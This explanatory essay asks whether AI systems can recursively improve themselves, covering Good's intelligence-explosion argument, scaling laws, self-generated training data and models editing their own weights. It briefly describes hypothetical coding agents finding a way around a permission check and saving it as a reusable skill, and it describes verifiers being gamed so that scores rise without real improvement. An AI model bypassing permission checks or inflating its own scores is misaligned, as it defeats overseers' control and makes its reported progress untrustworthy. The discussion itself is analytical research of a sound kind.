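# Can current AI systems recursively improve themselves, and what does the answer say about long-term risk?

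## What recursive self-improvement is, and where a system could change itself

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system makes a better AI system, which is then better at making the next one. A single system could rewrite parts of itself, or each system could help build its successor. For decades the idea was purely theoretical. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that it has only recently come to look plausible, because the leading models can now program, do mathematics and research, use software tools and work coherently for long periods. AI companies have begun to pursue it.

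People disagree about whether current systems are capable of recursive self-improvement. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that they are not, because a trained model is a fixed mathematical function that improves only when people gather more data and train it again. They call a model between prompts "just a static mathematical object". The reply is that this describes today's methods, and a new method could abruptly make recursive self-improvement possible, so its absence now does not settle the question of long-term risk.

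The answer affects how, and how early, to prepare. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026, warns that faster AI progress could outpace the work of measuring what systems can do, assessing the risks and testing safeguards. If every improvement has to wait for people to supply the next batch of data, there is probably time to do that work as the need appears. If not, developers have to do much of it beforehand, including setting warning thresholds, which are measurements that a developer fixes in advance and must act on once a system reaches them.

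### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

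Good's premises don't establish that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". Suppose the first machine designs a successor one per cent better than itself, that successor designs one half a per cent better, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the improvement levels off at about two per cent above the start. Good also assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so his argument doesn't cover a system that does a third of the design work and leaves the rest to people. And he compares the machine with any single person, whereas thousands of researchers, sharing tools and results, build today's models.

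Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, proposed a lower starting point: a seed AI, which need not surpass any human when it starts. In a 2007 passage quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he defined it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It would redesign its own thinking much as a programmer revises source code. It would need some general intelligence before its changes to itself helped, and Yudkowsky expected true recursion only after it understood itself well.

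Current models don't fit that picture well. Their abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and reading those numbers does not show how to improve them. More recent accounts therefore consider the whole system that produces new models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure can carry out together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the loop at the level of the research system, including training and deployment. Proving that no model can rewrite itself would therefore not settle whether a laboratory using many models can produce a better one.

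### Three questions to ask of a claimed self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" covers very different things. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and complain that labels such as self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve hide the difference between a model that rereads its draft and an agent that rewrites its own code. Three questions bring the difference out:

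1. Is the change kept?
2. Does it make the next change easier or better?
3. What do people still supply?

A model that thinks for longer can give a better answer without improving itself. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, or attempt a problem several times and pick the best attempt. This improves the answer, sometimes by more than switching to a larger model would, but the model is unchanged once the conversation ends.

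A passing change and a lasting one can look almost identical at first. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it without saving it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill and applies it in later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may inherit it. Both agents behaved the same way at the start, but only the one that saved the skill has changed as a system. The example also shows that a lasting change can be a bad one.

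Self-improvement requires a lasting change that makes the system better by some standard. A verifier is whatever applies that standard, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. With a weak verifier, a system can appear to improve when it has not. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, while the share of correct answers on a hidden measure stayed the same.

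Scientific American illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned without human games by playing itself millions of times, and within days it beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players. This is self-improvement, and within Go it is recursive in a way, since a stronger player makes a stronger practice opponent. But its designers fixed the learning procedure, and getting better at Go did not make the program better at designing learning procedures. Klainerman (2026) makes the same point about AlphaZero, the program's successor, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a mathematician's case against predictions of runaway self-improvement.

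An improvement counts as recursive when it also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. A rising benchmark score is not enough to establish this, because a system may improve for ten rounds using the same method throughout, or because it spent more computing power on each round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a cleaner comparison called the swap test. Researchers apply the original improvement procedure and a later version of it to the same starting system, with the same budget, then compare the two resulting systems on tasks that played no part in selecting the changes. If the later procedure produces the better system, the procedure itself has improved.

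Of the papers that Chen, Zhu and Zheng read, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure and 23 of those reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with the same budget. The other 22 may still be right, but their experiments cannot show whether the gains came from a better procedure, a better starting point or a bigger budget. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating improvement. To support a claim of acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many rounds and find that the gains grow from round to round.

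How complete the loop is depends on how much people are still involved. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic signal picks the changes while people audit the results and decide on release, and loops with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe the second kind. AI research automation means handing some or all AI research and engineering work to AI systems. In full recursive self-improvement, AI designs and builds its successors with no human work needed, though it would still run on chips and electricity. Klainerman, who doubts that full self-improvement is near, allows such a system computing resources, power and access to data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which takes the danger seriously, also allows reliance on human infrastructure, provided that anyone who claims autonomy specifies where people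 remain involved and how much.

Some researchers prefer a single scale. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports a Chinese proposal of September 2026 with five levels, from development led mostly by people to systems that create their own successors. A single scale is easy to remember, but it combines properties that need not rise together. Gong and colleagues stress this about their three similar dimensions (how long a change lasts, what the system may modify, and how much of the loop it runs). For example, a system could edit its own code for hours without supervision and get no better at editing, while another could make real progress on its own training method even though a person approves every step.

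### How developers make a current model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. *Understanding AI*, an introductory guide, gives the example of Llama, a family of openly available models that includes versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

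The weights start out more or less random. In pre-training, the model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next piece. The training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this many times. Developers can forecast the resulting error fairly well with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. But *Lossy self-improvement* points out that lower error in predicting text does not guarantee a model that people find more useful.

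Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program, and a verifier scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage the model learns largely from text it wrote itself, but people choose the tasks and set up the scoring, or build the systems that do so.

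Once a model is trained, developers usually leave its weights fixed while people use it. Most of its ability to act comes from the scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the program around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that answers a single prompt becomes an agent when it runs in a loop where it can run code, read the result, take notes and try again. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, so the model can often read and edit it.

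All of this takes computing power. Riemer and Peter estimate that a new training run requires tens of thousands of specialist chips. Developers also need chips from the same supply to run many smaller experiments, which help them choose the data, model design and training settings for the large run. A compute bottleneck occurs when the supply of computing power limits progress, however much research labour is available.

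### Four places where a change can be written

This process offers four places in which a lasting change can go:

- Training data and weights: a model writes thousands of worked solutions, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and a training run on the remainder changes the weights.
- Scaffold code: an agent edits its own tools, memory or instructions and keeps the edits that raise its test scores, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its coding software.
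- Training methods: AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some that help to train its own underlying language model.
- The research process: AI agents take over research tasks that people used to do, such as running an experiment and analysing the result, and so help to decide what goes into the next model.

A change to the verifier can occur in any of the four, and it deserves separate attention. Chen, Wang and Qu treat the verifier as its own category because every self-improving loop depends on some signal that stands in for human judgment. If a system rewrites its own definition of "better", its scores can go up even if it hasn't improved.

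The places also differ in generation time, which is how long it takes to get from a better system to the next system it helps build. An edit to a scaffold can take effect within minutes. New weights need a training run, and a new training method needs experiments before that run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also notes that a highly autonomous workflow may feed little back into AI development, because its outputs fail evaluation or never reach a successor model. In terms of the three questions, such a workflow needs few people but leaves no change behind.

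The research process is the widest of the four, since it can alter all the others, and it is where the large developers are using AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Labour uplift is how many times more research work a person does with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. Labour uplift can be large while acceleration stays modest, because experiments still have to wait for chips and because returns to research may fall, meaning that a given increase in effort produces less progress as ideas get harder to find. OpenAI says that its researchers contribute code faster and run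 more experiments, but it doubts that overall progress will speed up as much. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly writing over 80 per cent of the code that the company put into use, but this share does not measure acceleration either.

At the end of November 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, AI agents at AI companies were writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects they also proposed and tested their own ideas. People still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue, and no AI system was building its successor without them.

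## The argument that a trained model improves only by getting more data

People still take part in building every new model. That could reflect the tools of 2026, or it could follow from what a model is. Riemer and Peter take the second view when they call a trained model a static mathematical object. The argument bundles several claims together, and some of them hold up much better than others. In its strongest form it runs:

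1. A trained model is a fixed function. Using it doesn't change its weights.
2. The weights hold no readable design that the model could inspect and edit.
3. The training program, or optimiser, fits them to data.
4. Better models therefore come from more data and more computing power, and people have to supply both from outside.

The first three claims describe today's practice fairly well, but the conclusion follows only if the training recipe stays the same. The recipe is everything developers decide before training starts, such as the model's internal layout, the selection of text and the optimiser's settings. A better recipe can produce a better model from the same data and chips, and the argument doesn't rule out an AI system finding such a recipe.

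### Why being a fixed function excludes so little

Every program is a mathematical object, so calling a model one doesn't show that it can't produce improvement. A spreadsheet is a function from the numbers someone types in to the numbers on the screen. The optimiser is also a function, which takes a set of weights and a batch of text and returns slightly different weights. Its code stays the same throughout a training run, but by applying it repeatedly developers turn random numbers into a model that can write software, so a fixed function can produce improvement.

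The optimiser does work only because it receives data, as a sceptic will answer, but that argument relies on the need for data and no longer on the model being a fixed function. Whether a loop can add anything without fresh data is a separate question about information and verifiers. A fixed model can also behave differently from one day to the next, because an agent that saves notes and tools gives the same weights different input.

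Developers choose to keep a model's weights fixed after training, and they may choose otherwise. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that Google was investigating whether a model could keep learning from its use after training. Such a model's weights would no longer stay fixed between prompts, though it might still learn only from what people happened to show it.

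### Weights are more like compiled code

The claim about unreadable weights has better support. *Is recursive self improvement relevant in the deep learning* makes a fairly careful case for it. The post dates from the time of GPT-4 and appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been debated. It finds little resemblance between current models and Yudkowsky's seed AI. Training searches for weights that work, and the resulting network doesn't divide neatly into modules with one job each. The post argues that even good tools for looking inside a network would not let a model revise itself as a programmer revises a program. It concludes that self-improvement of Yudkowsky's kind largely doesn't apply to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models.

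One commenter replied that the weights are the wrong place to look for ways to improve a model, because they are "more like compiled code". Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. To improve the program, they edit the source and compile it again. For a language model, the source is the code that defines the network, collects the data, runs the training and deploys the finished model. That is all ordinary software, and current models can write and edit it. Training corresponds to compiling, although it takes far longer and costs far more.

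The LessWrong post accepts that feedback loops in AI development are probable. Its author doubts only that they would yield much, because each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last, and on this view no better algorithm will change that. Another commenter replied that people learn with far less data and energy than models do, so there must be much better methods, though perhaps not for today's kind of network.

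Cost is a harder objection to dismiss. One commenter imagined models designing candidate successors for a developer to train and compare, and guessed that a search would need several thousand candidates at two million dollars or more each, or several billion dollars in total at the prices of the time. This would be slow and expensive, but it would still be a self-improvement loop. The post's author does not find doubts about self-improvement reassuring about AI in general, and expects AI to become dangerous well before it could redesign its own mind.

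### What the 2022 scaling law says about data

The claim that gains come from data and computing power rests on real measurements. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads). They then fitted a scaling law to the results:

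L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

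To test their conclusions, the team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the law predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with that loss is, on average, about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Training on ten times as much data would lower the data penalty to 0.086 and the loss to about 1.86, equivalent to a choice among 6.4 tokens.

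Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants had lost accuracy in rounding. The error ranges in the 2022 paper were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Both sets of constants give a similar loss for Chinchilla, but they differ on how much more data would help:

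| Training data for a model with 70 billion weights | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Three times as much | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Ten times as much | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.90 |

On the re-estimate, ten times the data helps only about half as much as the 2022 constants suggest.

The practical advice from 2022 was to increase model size and data together, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice still holds after the formula's constants are corrected. The formula is weaker as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in computing power grew. Developers also no longer follow the 20-to-1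 ratio closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, whereas many developers now train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more data because its researchers had found that a smaller model trained on more text would make better use of the same computing power. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion weights and about 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla took about the same computing power, with a quarter of the weights and over four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. That result looks like excellent evidence for the data argument, but the extra tokens came from MassiveText, the same collection used for Gopher, in slightly different proportions, so DeepMind mostly didn't have to gather new text.

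### Getting more out of the same data

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives a toy example in which more data soon stops helping but a better method still helps. Suppose a coin produces heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple statistical rule, estimates the chance of heads by counting earlier results. Its estimate settles on one in three, and its average loss stays near 0.64 per flip whether it is given a hundred flips or a billion. A person notices that the pattern repeats every three flips, and after a dozen or so can predict the next one almost with certainty.

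A scaling law fitted to Laplace's rule would have a floor of 0.64, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable. E, the floor in the law for language models, may also partly reflect the training method. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the unpredictability of text, but they estimated it from one family of training methods, and the re-estimate moved it from 1.69 to 1.82 without any new experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues also called on future work to raise the two exponents, which would mean changing the law by changing the method.

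Data efficiency measures how much a model gains from each piece of data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares a new training method with a reference method by how much data the reference would need to reach the same loss. If it would need three times as much, the new method has tripled data efficiency. In the 2022 law, that replaces D with 3D, and Chinchilla's loss falls from 1.94 to 1.89. By definition, this is the same loss it would reach with three times the text. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can find such a method.

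Developers have a strong reason to look for ways to improve models without more data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing power developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. Under the 2022 scaling law, 3 per cent more data would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.001. If developers had only a fixed training recipe and new web text, progress from added data would nearly stop once they had used the existing text.

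Kim and colleagues simulated that situation by training models on only 200 million tokens. The usual recipe, which uses extra computing power to make more passes over the text and train larger models, soon stopped working. The models overfitted, meaning that they learned details specific to the training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text, and the loss began to rise. The team then raised weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing large, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and loss fell steadily as the models grew. It fell further when they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined method.

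That figure compares estimates of performance with unlimited computing power, so no one has trained the model it describes. The team also tested the method more directly by continuing to train existing models on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the default method did with 73 billion. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing power, but they also trained one small model to imitate eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

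*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a data efficiency of about 12.9 on 100 million tokens, using up to 960 passes over the text spread across many related models. Plain ensembling had already reached about 10, so the paper's refinements account for the smaller part of the gain. In one refinement, each model learns partly from the previous model's predictions. This adds no new text, but the previous model's full set of probabilities gives more information than the correct token alone, because it also indicates which wrong tokens were nearly right.

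A trained model can also get more out of old data. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search the kind of text they had trained on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, this raised scores about as much as pre-training with five times the computing power. Pre-training had evidently left much of the text's value unused.

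These experiments refute the claim that a model can improve only with more data, but they don't remove the need for computing power. Most of the methods use more computing power to reduce the amount of text needed, so a developer who runs short of data still needs chips. People found all of these methods, but the discoveries were a better value for a setting and better ways to combine models, which are the sort of changes an AI system can write into training code and test.

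### Chollet's case about the environment

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a broader version of the data argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", with experience of the world in place of text. He argued that an intelligence always belongs to a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. A child who grows up without human company doesn't develop ordinary human abilities, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little.

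In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience to master a particular problem, but objected that Chollet had not shown it needs a lot. He suggested that an AI system might learn in three days what takes a person thirty years, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the human tradition of Go in three days. He is right that needing some experience doesn't imply needing so much that progress will be slow. The AlphaGo Zero example is weaker, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and tell who has won. As the LessWrong author objected, broad real-world competence doesn't seem to lend itself to self-play in the same way.

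Chollet wrote that most systems already improve themselves, though people sometimes count him among those who think AI can't. Better factory robots help make better factory robots, and science produces instruments for more science. He argued that such loops don't cause runaway improvement, because once one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He later repeated this view in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, saying that recursive self-improvement is real but "no system exists in isolation". His position is compatible with AI systems that redesign their own training methods every month, as long as something else limits how fast they improve.

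Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about bottlenecks. He allowed that if researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, AI might advance only fifty times faster. He disagreed with Chollet about how much the bottlenecks would reduce the gain.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, including its point that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people had great influence. But he disagreed about science, which he thought had been accelerating because scientists use earlier results to get new ones. For example, quantum physics helps them build computers, which then help them do physics. This also bears on the data argument, because science progressed partly through better ways of using existing observations, as well as through new ones. But scientists did the work in that loop, so it doesn't show whether an AI system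 could take it over.

*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes Matthew Barnett, a more recent sceptic and co-founder of the company Mechanize, as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. Barnett was also one of the researchers who re-estimated the scaling law. His objection doesn't depend on what kind of object a model is, and measurements could show whether it is right.

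### What is the "self" that improves?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio asks people who expect recursive self-improvement what exactly the "self" is. He argues that recent gains come largely from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and that getting better at those doesn't make a system better at everything else it would need to build its successor. He adds that a system learning only from its own output would amplify what it already produces, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. For improvement to build on itself, something has to bring in variety, and teams of agents don't do this because they are all copies produced by the same training.

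His explanation of the recent gains fits poorly with the claim that models improve only when people gather more data. Reinforcement learning is a change in the training method, and a model trained that way learns largely from its own attempts. A defender of the claim could call those attempts data, but then "data" would include whatever a system produces and checks for itself, and the argument would no longer show that people have to supply it.

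Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents that had no access to the papers. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the scientists graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed, made poor use of feedback and didn't start again with a new idea. People were still supplying much of the judgement about what to try and when to give up. The next generation of models may narrow this gap in ability, whereas a proof about fixed functions would have applied to every generation.

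Whether current AI systems improve themselves depends on what counts as the "self". If it is only the weights, there is hardly any self-improvement, because the weights don't rewrite themselves. If it also includes the scaffold, there is some. The LessWrong post *recursive self improvement is three different things* describes better scaffolding as improvement "of systems, not of minds", and its author thinks this could be enough to cause great harm. If the "self" is a whole AI company, there is a great deal of improvement, but that "self" includes thousands of people. Salvaggio is right that claims about self-improvement often switch between these definitions. The widest definition matters most for long-term risk, since a more capable successor is just as capable whichever part of the company produced it.

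### What survives of the argument

There is a real limit on editing weights directly, though commenters on the LessWrong post suggested ways around it. One thought that AI systems might learn to predict the effect of changing particular weights, much as they learned to predict how proteins fold. The post's author doubted that anyone could get that information without doing the same computation as training. A third participant thought that even if such prediction were possible, ordinary training would probably be a more efficient way to get the same result. People have had some success with direct interventions. In one case, they made a maze-solving network head for the top right corner by adding a set of numbers to its internal state, but this didn't make it better at mazes. It is also hard to confirm that an edit has left everything else intact, because the check may be as complicated as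 the network. For now, improving a model's weights requires a training run, which takes time and chips.

How much data matters is still an open question. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that repeating text for up to four passes is nearly as good as using fresh text, after which new data help more. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured how well repeated and paraphrased text can replace new text. They found that it works less well as models grow and as data become more plentiful, so small-scale results may not carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues, however, extrapolated from their experiments that the gains from their methods would persist with more data. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) argues that once good text is scarce, adding more of it is no longer the only or most direct way to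 improve a model.

The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, since Qin and colleagues studied repetition and paraphrase while Kim and colleagues relied on weight decay and ensembles. But both teams worked at small scale. Qin and colleagues used models of up to 600 million weights, and Chinchilla, already an old model, was trained on 7,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. If the gains disappear at full scale, the supply of new data will keep limiting progress, much as Riemer and Peter say. If the gains hold, the pace of progress will depend in good part on how quickly people or AI systems find better training methods.

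## Testing whether a model can produce its own training data

If human text is running short, developers could train a model on its own text. Salvaggio compares this to putting a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, and he is right that a model that simply copies its own output can only amplify what is already there. The methods that work add a filter, as reinforcement learning does. The model attempts problems (which it may have written itself), a verifier picks out the good attempts, and the model trains on those. The updated model then repeats the process.

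*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-improvement" as a loop that people build and start, but that must then run without them. The loop may include teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside parts.

### Why checking can teach a model anything

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check that pair. A model that rarely produces the right answer may still be able to identify it, and training the model on the correct answers it identifies makes it produce them more often.

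Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement, the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(answers after filtering) − J(all answers)

J is the average score, such as the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, and its verifier accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. This makes 64 per cent of the kept answers right, so the gap is 24 points. Training on them can raise the model's accuracy towards 64 per cent, even though more than a third of them are wrong. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero, and generating more answers won't help.

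Song and colleagues had each model generate 128 answers to every question and grade them itself. The smallest models had no gap. Among the others, the gap grew with pre-training compute under some grading methods, once the team adjusted for how much room each model had left to improve. Most models gained nothing on factual questions, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a date can't pick out the right one either. When the team repeated the loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds in both large and small models. By then a model had gained what it could from its own grading, and further progress would have needed a better grader.

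### From known answers to problems the model sets itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero could be trained on reliably scored games because the rules of a board game determine who has won. Few uses of language have such rules. A 2022 method called STaR got around this by using questions and correct answers that people had supplied. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question and was then trained on the reasoning that led to the right answer.

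Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards extends this to any problem whose answer a program can check. People no longer have to write example solutions, but they still have to collect problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its system with others that had trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 problems.

Zhao and colleagues had the model set the problems as well. It writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The training program then hides one of these three parts, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from several examples. Python checks the answer. The model's reward for setting a problem is one minus the share of its own attempts that succeed, so the reward is 0.875 for a problem it solves once in eight attempts. The reward is zero if all the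 attempts succeed or all fail. The only example the team supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

A coding model with 7 billion weights went from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. But a Llama model gained less from problems it generated itself (3.2 points) than from human-made ones (4.5). The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, since all these models had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code.

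In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without even the Python interpreter. They made two copies of the model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, even if it is wrong. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver gives that answer half the time, and the training set keeps only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) gives the general reason for such rules, which is that a model learns little from data that are too simple or too hard for it at the time.

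Training on self-generated questions raised the 4-billion-parameter R-Zero model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on human-labeled questions raised the average to about 50.5, so the self-generated questions were almost as effective.

R-Zero includes something close to the swap test for recursive improvement. The team trained one copy of a Solver on questions from an untrained Challenger and another copy on questions from a trained Challenger. The second copy scored 3.7 points higher. The system had become better at producing its own training data, although training the Challenger took extra computing power. But the gains didn't keep building over successive rounds. In one series of measurements, the scores after each round were 48.1, 48.4, 49.1 and then 46.5.

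### Models that edit their own weights

A model can also help decide how it is trained. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a set of statements that follow from the passage. A short training run on those statements changes the model's weights. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score is the reward used to train it to write better self-edits.

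Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers, hardly more than the 32.7 per cent with no training. Training on notes the model wrote before any reinforcement learning gave 39.7 per cent, notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3, and SEAL's notes, after two rounds of reinforcement learning, gave 47.0. So the model had learned to write notes that were more useful for its own training. But training on later notes gradually erased what the model had learned from earlier ones, and the reward depended on reference questions and answers supplied with each passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) adds that people designed the template for the notes, and that the test measures how well the notes help the model retain a passage. It doesn't measure whether they make the model better at learning the next passage.

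In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights access those weights, see its graded answers to practice problems, and run itself up to 20 times per session. The software blocked any form of training, so the model had to write code that changed the weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 points, from about 57 to 64 per cent.

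The whole 6.6-point gain in accuracy came from one edit, made in the last of eight sessions. Accuracy never fell from one session to the next, but the improvements didn't build on each other, because every session began from the original weights. Five sessions ended without an edit. The model submitted edits in the other three, and each new edit replaced the previous one. The final edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type. Afterwards, fewer answers ran into the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. The edit seems to have made the model better at finishing its answers, and there is little sign that it knew more mathematics.

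Even so, this is an exception to the rule that better weights require a training run, and it weakens the claim that a model can find nothing useful by inspecting its weights. In a second test, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer with noise, and the model then solved nothing. The undamaged model examined this copy, found the faulty part and limited its extreme values. This raised accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent before the damage. Models with 4 and 9 billion weights made random changes that broke them.

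### The objection that information can't come from nothing

There is a mathematical argument that none of this should work. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model that trains only to imitate its predecessor. Let Q be the predecessor's probabilities for each possible text and R the successor's. The successor's average loss on the predecessor's output is

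H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the predecessor's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The best successor is therefore an exact copy, so training a model only to imitate itself gives it no direction in which to improve.

The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. Zenil and colleagues call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They exempt self-play under fixed rules, programs whose speed a trusted benchmark measures, and proofs that a proof checker can reject. In each case the model may write nearly all the data, but something outside it decides what counts as success. Absolute Zero is exempt for the same reason. Their more troubling point is that a system that keeps improving across many fields would also have to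 improve its standards of judgement, and the more of those standards it writes itself, the fewer outside checks it has on its mistakes.

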